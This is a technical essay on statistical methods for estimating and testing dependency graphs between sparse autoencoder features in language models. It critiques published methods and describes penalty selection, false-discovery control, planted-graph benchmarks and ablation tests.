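The order of the layers can't direct the edges of a graph that uses only one layer. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, nevertheless estimate a directed graph from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. They trained small SAEs with 256 features on three sets of reasoning questions, averaged the activations over each question, and kept the 64 most active features. They then fitted

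$$\min_W\ \|C - CW\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|W\|_1 + \lambda_2\big(\operatorname{tr}(e^{W\circ W}) - 64\big),$$

where $C$ has one row per question and $W\circ W$ squares each entry of $W$. The last term is zero only if the graph has no loops. Each graph had between 226 and 260 edges, estimated from 300 questions.

The scale of the features can determine which direction the fit gives each arrow. If two features have correlation $\rho$, an arrow from $i$ to $j$ lowers the squared error by $\rho^2$ times the variance of $j$. Ignoring the penalties, the better-fitting arrow therefore points to the feature with the larger variance, and multiplying a feature by ten can reverse it. If the variances are equal, both directions fit equally well. Yin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Reisach and colleagues that found this effect in synthetic benchmarks, where sorting variables by variance often did as well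 as methods of this kind. CircuitLasso avoids this problem because it takes the order of the features from the network.

The loop penalty is also weaker than it looks. Two features joined by arrows of weight 0.1 in both directions add only 0.0001 to it. The three fitted graphs have penalties of about 0.0005, so they could contain several such loops.

Meherab and colleagues evaluate the graph with a Causal Fidelity Score. They select the 20 features with the most outgoing edges, set each to zero, and measure the average change in the features it points to. They divide this by the change from zeroing a randomly chosen feature, and cap the ratio at 10. Features selected using their graphs averaged 5.65, compared with 3.38 for features with the highest variance, 2.48 for those with the largest activations, and 1.03 for random ones.

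The calculation takes place inside the fitted equation $CW$, and GPT-2 never runs. If feature $i$ becomes zero, the prediction for feature $j$ changes by $W_{ij}$ times the old value of $i$. The measured effect of feature $i$ is therefore

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n |c_{ni}|\Big) \times \big(\text{average } W_{ij} \text{ over its outgoing edges}\big),$$

with $c_{ni}$ the activation of feature $i$ on question $n$. The graph that selects the features also determines how large their effects are, so a high score says nothing about the network.

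Features without outgoing edges raise the score further, because their effect is zero and the ratio reaches the cap. If half of the features have no outgoing edges and the others all have equal effects, the selected features score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. This is close to the reported value, even though no selected feature has a larger effect than any other feature with edges. Under the same assumptions, randomly selected features would score 2.75. The reported random score is 1.032 on all three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap and suggest comparing only features with outgoing edges.

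### Influence across tokens

Text has an order of its own, since each token comes after the previous ones. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use it to direct edges within a layer. They learn the features and the graph together, from the model

$$x_t = A z_t, \qquad z_t = M z_t + \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + \varepsilon_t.$$

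Here $x_t$ is the network's internal state at token $t$, $z_t$ contains the feature values, and the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. $M$ holds the links between features at the same token, and $B_\tau$ holds the links from features $\tau$ tokens earlier. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus lasso penalties on $\varepsilon_t$, $M$ and every $B_\tau$.

Fitting features and graph together raises the question of whether the data determine both. In the preprint, Song and colleagues relied on a theorem for nonlinear models. In the version for the NeurIPS conference, Song and colleagues explain that one assumption of that theorem can't hold in a linear model, and they prove a new result under these conditions:

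- The noise terms are independent of one another and over time, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- The feature directions are linearly independent, so there are no more features than dimensions.
- The matrix $B_L$ for the longest delay has full rank.
- The process is stable, so the effect of any one token dies out.

Even then, the features are not fully determined if any same-token links exist. For some invertible matrix $S$, a model with directions $AS$ and suitably altered links can fit equally well. To rule this out, Song and colleagues require that, in $M$, each feature that affects others at the same token affects at least one feature that no other feature affects. They also require the fit to favour sparse links. The features are then unique except for their order and scale.

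Several of these conditions conflict with how people use SAEs. Most of the published examples come from a dictionary with 3,072 features for Pythia-160M, whose internal state has 768 dimensions, so the feature directions can't be linearly independent. In the preprint, Song and colleagues argue that sparse activations can make the features recoverable anyway, but the new proof assumes linear independence. The rank condition is also demanding, because with a maximum delay of 20 tokens, it requires every feature to influence something exactly 20 tokens later.

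In synthetic tests with up to 1,024 features, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An existing nonlinear method ran out of memory with more than 200 features. These tests used as many dimensions as features and a chain of same-token links, which satisfies the extra condition on $M$. They support the theory but do not cover 3,072 features in 768 dimensions.

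For a test on real text, Song and colleagues picked patterns with an obvious order, such as legal documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". They scored each pattern by dividing the coefficient for the expected link by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The scores were 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails. A standard SAE followed by regression scored below 1 on all three.

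This ratio favours sparse matrices. If 1 per cent of the coefficients are nonzero and all have the same size, each of those scores about 10, whereas if all the coefficients are nonzero and equal in size, with random signs, each scores about 1. The regression used for comparison has no stated penalty, so part of the gap could come from sparsity alone. Finding the expected link is still somewhat informative, because most entries in a sparse matrix are zero.

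The delayed links reflect the text more than the network. Attention in layer 6 reads the states that layer 5 produced at earlier tokens, so when a model reads a fixed document, a layer-5 feature at one token cannot influence a layer-5 feature at the next. The strong link that Song and colleagues found from nationalities, such as "Japanese", to the nouns after them can come from word order or from shared causes in earlier layers. To estimate influence inside the network, one would regress a feature on features from an earlier layer at the same and earlier tokens.

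### Linking adjacent layers by correlation

Deng and colleagues connect features in adjacent layers using correlation rather than regression. For each token of a prompt, they take the five most active SAE features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They draw an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if the two features' activations correlate above 0.9 across that prompt's tokens. They then remove features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus, and treat each connected group as a component.

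This rule is easy to satisfy because a prompt has so few tokens. If two features each fire once, both on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, regardless of how strongly either one activates. The arrows therefore mostly connect features that respond to the same word or phrase as it passes through the layers. This is a sensible way to collect everything the model represents about China, but it doesn't separate direct links from indirect ones.

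The components affect the model's answers. In questions about countries, Deng and colleagues switched off the component for one country and amplified the component for another, and the answer changed to match the second country in 96 per cent of cases. Changing the relation, such as from capital city to language, worked in 93 per cent of cases, and changing both at once worked in 90 per cent. Using only the most influential feature lowered these rates to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. For verbs, the full components worked much less often, with rates of 48, 23 and 19 per cent.

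These interventions change whole groups of features in several layers at once. They are evidence that the group contains the right features, but they don't test the arrows between those features, because entirely different arrows would have given the same results. Deng and colleagues also selected and sometimes merged the components by hand, using rules that varied by task.

### Connections computed from weights

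An analyst who has the network's weights can calculate some connections instead of estimating them. In the example with A, B and C, the effects of 0.5 would be visible in the weights, with no need to separate the two routes by regression. *Attribution graphs*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), work this way. They replace the MLP layers with transcoders and hold the attention patterns and normalisation terms at their values for one prompt. The input to feature $j$, before its threshold, is then a sum:

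$$u_j = \sum_i z_i\,w_{ij} + \text{contributions from errors, token embeddings and biases}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the gradient of $u_j$ with respect to $z_i$, so one backward pass from feature $j$ gives the weights for all its sources. The edge from $i$ to $j$ has the value $z_i w_{ij}$. If A and B have activations of 2 and 1 on the prompt, and each has a weight of 0.5 to C, they contribute 1.0 and 0.5 to C.

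Correlated features cause no difficulty here. Hunger and "-self" may appear together in every sentence, but the edge between them is zero unless one feature's output reaches the other's input. The contributions also add up exactly to the target's input, whereas a regression leaves a remainder. But fixing the attention patterns hides the effect of any feature that works by changing where the model attends. A regression can detect this effect but can't identify its cause.

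An attribution graph also describes only one prompt, and Deng and colleagues note that it can contain hundreds of densely connected nodes. CircuitLasso gives one graph for a whole dataset. One can build a general graph from weights alone by taking the dot products of decoder directions with encoder rows. Yin and colleagues mention a related method by Laptev and colleagues (2025), which builds graphs from decoder weights without any data.

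Interference makes these general weights hard to interpret. In a space of 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of 0.036. If a later feature has a real weight of 0.1 to one of 32,768 earlier features, about 90 unrelated features will have larger positive weights by chance. Most of these chance weights never matter, because the features they connect rarely fire together.

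Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a measure of co-activation. One version, which they call target-weighted expected residual attribution, is

$$\tilde w_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}.$$

The fraction is the average activation of source $i$, with more weight on tokens where target $j$ is strongly active. Suppose all activations are 0 or 1. If the source of the real link fires on half of the tokens where the target fires, the link's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For an unrelated source that fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens, a chance weight of 0.15 falls to 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015.

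Unlike in a correlation graph, co-activation can't create an edge here, because a pair with a weight of zero stays at zero. It only reduces the weights of edges that the network seldom uses. An accidental weight between two features that often fire together remains, as it should, because the first feature does change the second one's input. But the measure fails for suppression. If one feature always silences another, the two never fire together, so the adjusted weight is zero however negative the original was.

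The weights could also improve a regression between layers if each pair of features had its own lasso penalty, set lower where the weights provide a strong path. Pairs that only appear in the same sentences, such as hunger and "-self", would then need much stronger statistical evidence to get an edge. The penalty should stay finite for every pair, because the direct weights don't capture routes through attention or through features that the dictionary lacks.

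## Testing which edges to believe

Every estimator described so far returns a graph at any penalty. The analyst has to choose the penalty and then find out which of the surviving edges are real.

### Choosing the penalty

Cross-validation tends to keep false edges because a penalty high enough to remove them also shrinks the true coefficients, which worsens predictions. Suppose a feature has five strong neighbours among 1,000 uncorrelated candidates. The penalty with the lowest expected prediction error also admits about 30 false neighbours. A penalty 1.5 times as high would admit about one, and with 10,000 observations it would raise the prediction error by only 0.2 per cent.

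The *extended Bayesian information criterion* (EBIC), which Bhalla and colleagues used for their Ising model, charges for each edge directly. For a Gaussian graph with a set of edges $E$, the analyst picks the penalty that minimises

$$-2\ell + |E|\log n + 4\gamma\,|E|\log p,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $n$ the number of observations, $p$ the number of features and $\gamma$ a constant between 0 and 1, often 0.5. With a million independent tokens and 131,072 features, an edge then pays for itself if its partial correlation exceeds about 0.006. If dependence within documents makes those tokens worth only 91,000, the cut-off should be about 0.020. An analyst who enters the raw token count will keep many edges that the data do not support.

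EBIC should use the likelihood of a refitted graph, in which the chosen edges carry no penalty. In the A–B–C chain, the graphical lasso drops the false edge only at penalties of 0.6 or more, which also weaken the true edges so much that the model fits badly. With 1,000 observations, the correct graph's log-likelihood is about 730 units lower than that of the three-edge graph fitted with a penalty near zero. EBIC penalizes the third edge by only about 5 units, so it keeps the false edge. After refitting, both graphs fit about equally well, and EBIC usually drops the false edge.

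*Stability selection*, also from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, replaces the single fit with many. The analyst draws perhaps 100 random halves of the documents, estimates a graph on each half over a range of penalties, and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves. If each half yields $q$ edges on average out of $M$ possible pairs, the expected number of false edges is at most

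$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{M}.$$

With 131,072 features and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 10 false edges even if each half yields 262,000 edges. However, the bound assumes that chance edges are equally likely to fall on any unconnected pair, and in the Gemma 2 27B pilot they fell repeatedly on certain pairs. If only 1 per cent of pairs are prone to chance edges, the bound rises to 1,000. The bound also requires $\pi$ to exceed one half, so it doesn't cover the pilot, which kept edges that appeared in as few as 2 of its 30 samples.

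StARS (stability approach to regularisation selection) uses resampling to choose the penalty. At each penalty, an edge that appears in a share $\theta$ of the subsamples has an instability of $2\theta(1-\theta)$. The analyst starts from a high penalty and lowers the penalty until the average instability over all pairs reaches a limit, usually 0.05. This limit is far too loose for a large dictionary. The instability of one pair is at most 0.5, so the average can reach 0.05 only when at least a tenth of all pairs, or 859 million, vary between subsamples. The recommended subsample size of $10\sqrt n$ is also too small. For a million tokens it is 10,000, in which an average feature fires about ten times.

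Neither kind of resampling can remove an error that occurs in every subsample. With enough data and a penalty of 0.1, the graphical lasso finds the false A–C edge in every half of the data, so that edge looks perfectly stable.

### Null data that keep indirect dependence

Another way to count false edges is to run the same procedure on artificial data built without the edges. The pilot's shuffled controls remove both direct and indirect dependence, so an indirectly dependent pair such as A–C passes that test as easily as a directly dependent one.

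A test of direct dependence needs artificial data that lack only the direct link. The *conditional randomisation test* creates them for one pair at a time:

1. Fit a model of A's distribution given every feature except C.
2. For each token, draw a new value of A from this model.
3. Recompute the statistic that links A and C, such as their correlation or a lasso coefficient.
4. Repeat $K$ times. If $r$ of the artificial statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+r)/(1+K)$.

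In the chain, the new values of A are $0.8B$ plus fresh noise. They correlate with C exactly as strongly as the real values do, because the whole of that correlation came through B:

| Pair | Real correlation | After shuffling A | After drawing A from the conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.51 |
| A–C | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Against the shuffled data, both pairs look real. Against the conditional data, only A–B does.

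The test depends on the model used in the first step. In the earlier example where A jumps at the third level of B, a straight-line model would produce artificial values that depend too little on B, and the test would keep the false edge. The model also has to reproduce how long a feature stays active. If real activations persist through a document but the artificial ones change independently from token to token, the artificial statistics vary too little and chance links look significant. Using one token per document avoids this problem but discards most of the data.

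With $K$ draws per pair, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+K)$, so the number of draws limits how many pairs an analyst can test. To pick 57,047 edges from 8.6 billion pairs with at most 10 per cent false on average, the p-values would have to be below about $7\times10^{-7}$, which takes 1.5 million draws per pair. Choosing candidate edges on one set of documents and testing only those on another takes much less computation.

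### Knockoffs

*Model-X knockoffs* avoid the repeated draws by adding one artificial copy of every feature to a single regression. Swapping any group of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged, and the copies must carry no information about the outcome that the originals don't. A copy of A therefore has the same correlation with B as A does, but no direct link to the outcome.

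The analyst then computes $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, the coefficient of feature $j$ minus that of its copy, both in absolute value. If feature $j$ has no direct link to the outcome, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values estimates the number of strongly positive ones that arose by chance. The method keeps every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

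$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}} \le q.$$

This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported, at or below $q$.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome was whether a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 features, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences and selected 129 of them at $q = 0.1$. The threshold was 0.158, so at most 11 features could have had a value of −0.158 or less.

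Enkhbayar concludes that about 75 per cent of the features carry no signal for the task, but the test does not establish this. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar also treats the features with the most negative values as misleading patterns, although features with no link to the task should produce some negative values by chance. The guarantee requires the right joint distribution, but the copies came from a Gaussian approximation to activations that are not Gaussian.

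That study tested features against labels rather than against one another. To estimate a graph, an analyst could run the method once per feature, with that feature as the outcome. But the formula's numerator is at least 1, so at $q = 0.1$ each run must select at least ten neighbours or none. The pilot's graph averaged 0.87 edges per feature, and in a graph that sparse, most features would end up with no edges. Using one threshold for all the regressions together would help, but the guarantee for a single run does not cover it.

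The method also misses most real links when the table contains near-duplicate features. Enkhbayar's construction limits the difference between a feature and its copy to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99, every feature in the table must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own copy, so the regression can barely distinguish a feature from its copy.

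### P-values from debiased regressions

Lasso coefficients don't come with usable p-values because the penalty pulls them towards zero. A *debiased* lasso estimates what the penalty removed and adds it back:

$$\hat\beta^{\,d} = \hat\beta + \frac1n M X^\top(y - X\hat\beta).$$

Here $X$ contains the predictors, $y$ is the target feature and $M$ is an approximate inverse of the predictors' covariance matrix. In the chain with unlimited data and a penalty of 0.1, the lasso regression for C gives A a coefficient of 0 and B a coefficient of 0.7. The correction leaves A's coefficient at 0 and adds 0.1 to B's, which restores the true values of 0 and 0.8.

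Under suitable conditions each debiased coefficient is approximately Gaussian, so dividing it by its standard error gives a z-score and hence a p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule keeps the $k$ edges with the smallest p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $qk/m$. This holds the false discovery rate at or below $q$ when the tests are independent or positively related. A stricter version, which works under any dependence between the tests, divides $q$ by about 23 for 8.6 billion pairs.

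These p-values are least reliable for rare features, as was the pilot's screening test. For pairs involving these features, simulating the null distribution is safer than relying on the formula.

### Planted graphs

All these tests rely on assumptions that real activations may violate. A planted graph shows how often the whole procedure is right, at least on data that resemble the real thing. A useful protocol has six steps:

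1. Draw a sparse graph that includes chains, hubs, rings, diamonds and negative links.
2. Sample firing patterns from an Ising model with that graph. Use realistic firing rates, and draw a strength for each firing.
3. Give each feature a direction and add the active features together in a space with fewer dimensions than features. Use random directions in one version and let linked features overlap in another.
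4. Train an SAE on the resulting vectors without showing it the true features.
5. Match the SAE's features to the true ones by when they fire as well as by direction, then estimate the graph.
6. Compute *precision*, the share of estimated edges that are real, and *recall*, the share of real edges that the estimate contains.

The last two steps are worth repeating on the true activations and on readings taken with the true directions. If the estimator fails on the true activations, a better SAE will not help. If it works there but fails on readings with the true directions, interference is the likely cause. If its performance drops further with the trained SAE, the dictionary is probably responsible for that drop.

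Simple accuracy is useless as a score because, in a graph of 4,096 features and 8,192 edges, an estimate with no edges is correct for 99.9 per cent of pairs. The most informative false edges connect features that share a neighbour, because conditioning should remove these edges.

A feature that the SAE misses can act as a hidden common cause, making its neighbours dependent in the measured data even if the planted graph has no edge between them. An estimator that joins those neighbours describes the measured data correctly but adds an edge that isn't in the planted graph, so it makes sense to score it against both.

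Existing synthetic benchmarks cover part of this protocol. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) planted groups of correlated features in a space with fewer dimensions than features, but used them to measure how well SAEs learn the features. *SynthSAEBench* runs the same kind of test on a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Among the SAEs it tested, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, detected the true features best. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained with the true labels reached 0.974.

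Those scores concern features, but the benchmark also contains a graph that nobody appears to have used. It arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of a parent fires at a time. This gives 10,752 parent–child links and 16,128 sibling links. Another 18,432 pairs consist of a feature and a more distant ancestor. An estimator of direct dependence should leave these pairs out, because they are linked only through the features between them. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, so even if it learned the most frequent ones perfectly, it would contain both ends of only 3,968 parent–child links.

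The benchmark's other source of correlation is less suitable because it leaves no sparse graph to recover. It makes the features' correlation matrix the sum of a low-rank matrix and a diagonal matrix, which is equivalent to adding 25 hidden common causes. The inverse of such a matrix generally has no zeros. An analyst should switch this source off or replace it.

Training an SAE on correlated features can distort the pairs of interest. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE with too few active features mixes correlated features according to the sign of their correlation, even when their true directions are perpendicular. A planted test should therefore vary the SAE's number of active features and include correlated features, since a test with only independent features will miss this problem.

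The scoring procedure needs its own controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared SAEs trained on the same synthetic data against a perfect "oracle" and three deliberately damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with a scrambled decoder. It also tracked scores during training on a real model. Two measures from a standard test suite failed. Both measure how a classifier changes when selected features are removed, and in some settings both gave worse scores as the SAE trained for longer. A graph score should likewise rank the oracle first and the random SAEs last before anyone uses it to compare estimators.

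Chanin's repeated runs give a rule for such comparisons. If five runs with different random seeds have a standard deviation of $s$, two single-run scores must differ by about $3.9s$ before the difference is reliable. For example, if precision has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, an improvement from 0.70 to 0.75 in one run is below the threshold of about 0.08.

### Networks with known wiring

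Neuroscientists have tested the same methods on a closely related problem, which is to recover the connections between neurons from their activity. The Connectomics Challenge supplied simulated recordings of networks with 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 connections. Each recording had 179,500 time points and imitated calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active. Sutera, Joly and colleagues (2014), in *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging*, describe the winning method, which filters the signals and ranks pairs by partial correlation. On one of the networks, the results were:

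| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, raw signals | 0.777 | 0.070 |
| Partial correlation, filtered signals | 0.931 | 0.326 |
| Partial correlation, averaged over filter settings | 0.937 | 0.391 |
| Partial correlation, tuned for the challenge | 0.943 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary correlation, filtered signals | 0.886 | 0.153 |
| Generalised transfer entropy | 0.890 | 0.171 |
| GENIE3, based on random forests | 0.892 | 0.232 |

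AUROC is the probability that a real connection ranks above a randomly chosen unconnected pair. AUPRC is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.015. Conditioning more than doubled the AUPRC of ordinary correlation but raised AUROC by only 0.045. In a sparse graph, a method can have a high AUROC and still return mostly false edges.

The filters mattered even more than conditioning. They kept sharp rises in the signal and gave less weight to moments when the whole network was active. Partial correlation without the filters did worse than ordinary correlation with them. Genre and other influences also act on many SAE features at once, so an analyst might gain more from preparing the data better than from using a better estimator.

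Sutera and colleagues warn that their tuned version overfits the simulator. They adjusted it on one network and checked it by submitting 145 entries to the challenge. Anyone who tunes an estimator on a planted graph runs the same risk. The final score should therefore come from other graphs, made with different settings.

Partial correlation gives both directions of a pair the same score. A perfect undirected graph would still have reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on one of the networks, so most of the remaining errors had causes other than direction.

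Das and Fiete (2020) identified one such cause in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*. They simulated networks in which neurons strongly influence one another, and found that sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between highly correlated neurons that have none, even with unlimited data from every neuron. The errors arose because the model used for inference didn't match the real dynamics, so it left some indirect correlation unexplained. The curved relation between A, B and C produced a false edge in the same way. Some mismatch is unavoidable with SAE features, so a planted test with only weak links would be too optimistic.

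For real brains, the true wiring is rarely available. Lynn reports that the links inferred from recordings share several statistical properties with synapses, such as sparsity. This is weaker evidence than a match between individual links and synapses would be, because a wrong graph can be just as sparse as the right one.

### Ablating the source of an edge

Researchers can change any internal value in a language model and rerun the computation, which they cannot do with a brain. To test an edge from feature A in an early layer to feature C in a later one, they can set A to zero while freezing everything between A and C, much as Hanna and Ameisen did, and see whether C changes.

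Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the weight of an edge this way. They replace the source with its value from another prompt, keep the intermediate features at their values from the original prompt, and compute the new value of the target. They then measure how that change in the target affects the model's output. To test a dependency graph, one can stop at the target:

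$$\Delta_C = C\big(\text{A set to 0, intermediates fixed}\big) - C\big(\text{original run}\big).$$

In the earlier example, $C = 0.5A + 0.5B$ plus noise and $B = 0.6A$ plus noise. If A is 2 on a token, ablating A lowers C by 1.6 when B is allowed to change, but by only 1.0 when B is held fixed. The regression on both A and B predicted 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the edge from A to C passes. With real features, the analyst can compare predicted and measured changes across many tokens on which A fires.

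The fixed part should include the SAE's reconstruction error, as in the circuits of Marks and colleagues, because influence can also pass through whatever the SAE doesn't represent. In the residual stream, the features and the error together make up the whole state, so fixing both at layer 2 cuts off all influence from layer 1 on layer 3, and every edge that skips a layer has a direct effect of zero. Such edges can be tested only if the nodes are outputs of separate attention and MLP layers.

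Rerunning the model for every edge takes a lot of computation, so Marks and colleagues use gradients as an approximation. They multiply the change in A by the slope of C with respect to A, holding the intermediate features constant. They found that the simplest gradient method underestimates the effects of features in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the original and changed values was considerably more accurate.

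A good test also needs pairs without edges. The analyst can sample edges at random and match each one with an unconnected pair of features from the same two layers that has a similar correlation. If direct effects are no more common among the edges than among the matched pairs, conditioning has not helped to find links inside the model.

### When ablation gives a misleading zero

Ablating A can have no effect even when the two features are connected. The simplest reason is that A never fires where it should, as happened with two of the 22 matched features in Bal's well-trained SAE and 17 of the 22 in a poorly trained one. Some of these features still changed the output when Bal increased their activation, so it is worth increasing A's activation as well as ablating it.

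Redundancy can also hide an effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating such features significantly lowered the model's score for the matching word in 178 of 208 layers. But whether the effect lasted depended on who had trained the SAE. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. With two other families of SAEs on the same base models, the damage lasted. A missing effect may therefore reflect the dictionary more than the network, and an edge that passes in one SAE should be tested in another.

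### Activation scores and intervention effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why activation data alone cannot establish whether an intervention will work. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a later part of the network reads only the second. A regression on the first feature gives a slope of 1, but changing only that feature has no effect. Collecting more ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two features never differ in it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the network in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, those activations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

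They also split the error of a linear prediction into three parts:

$$\text{predicted effect} - \text{first-order effect} = \text{curvature} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{covariance}.$$

The curvature term arises when the slope across prompts differs from the network's average local slope. The omitted-variable term covers whatever usually changes with the feature but stays fixed during the intervention. The covariance term matters when the network is more sensitive on prompts where the feature is strong, so it can be large when an analyst ablates a rarely firing feature.

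In the median case, the first-order effect on the model's answer was only 3 to 5 per cent of the size that a regression on one feature implied, across four combinations of model and SAE from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When an ablation changed the answer, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the regressions did so in 17 to 35 per cent.

The regressions did worse than coin-flipping, partly because of how Guo and colleagues scored them. The regressions used only activations at the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no change for features that fire only earlier, and each such prediction counted as wrong. Averaging activations over all positions fixed most of this problem, but the predicted effects were still too large overall.

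A dependency graph conditions on many features at once, so its coefficients could do better than these single-feature regressions. Guo and colleagues also tried a selection method that accounts for dependence between features. In three of the four models, the sets of features it chose had smaller effects on the answer than sets chosen by gradients, but in Gemma-2-2B they had larger effects. All these tests concern links from features to the model's answer, and no similar comparison has yet been published for links between features.

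Gradients become less accurate as the change to a feature grows. They matched the measured effects almost exactly for small changes and still gave the right sign at the largest activation a feature normally reaches. At five times that activation, more than half of the predictions were off by over half the true effect.

### Testing an edge within one layer

Ablation can't confirm an edge between two features, A and C, of the same layer. Setting A to zero after encoding leaves C unchanged at that position, whether or not the edge is real. Subtracting A's direction from the hidden state and encoding it again may change C, but this shows that the two directions overlap, so it is a check for interference.

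Changing an earlier layer is more informative. Suppose A and C are in layer 6 and the analyst suspects that a feature B in layer 5 drives both. If ablating B lowers both A and C, B is a shared cause. The analyst can then add B's activations to the table and estimate the graph again. If the edge A–C disappears, B accounted for it. If the edge remains, A and C may share another cause, or B may be poorly measured in the table.

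Editing the text can help show whether one feature helps activate another or the two merely tend to appear together. For an edge between a feature for cooking verbs and one for units of measure, the analyst could compare the cooking feature's activation at "chop" in "Take 200 grams of onions and chop them" and "Take some onions and chop them". The edited words have to come before "chop", because in models like GPT-2 later words cannot affect earlier positions. If the cooking feature's activation stays the same across many such pairs, the units were not helping to activate it, and the edge more likely reflects how people write recipes.

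An analyst can apply the same idea to a whole corpus by collecting texts in which cooking verbs appear equally often with and without units, then estimating the graph again. An edge that disappears came from the original mix of texts. The two features really were dependent in the first corpus, so the edge wasn't a statistical error, but it would be wrong to read it as a connection inside the model.
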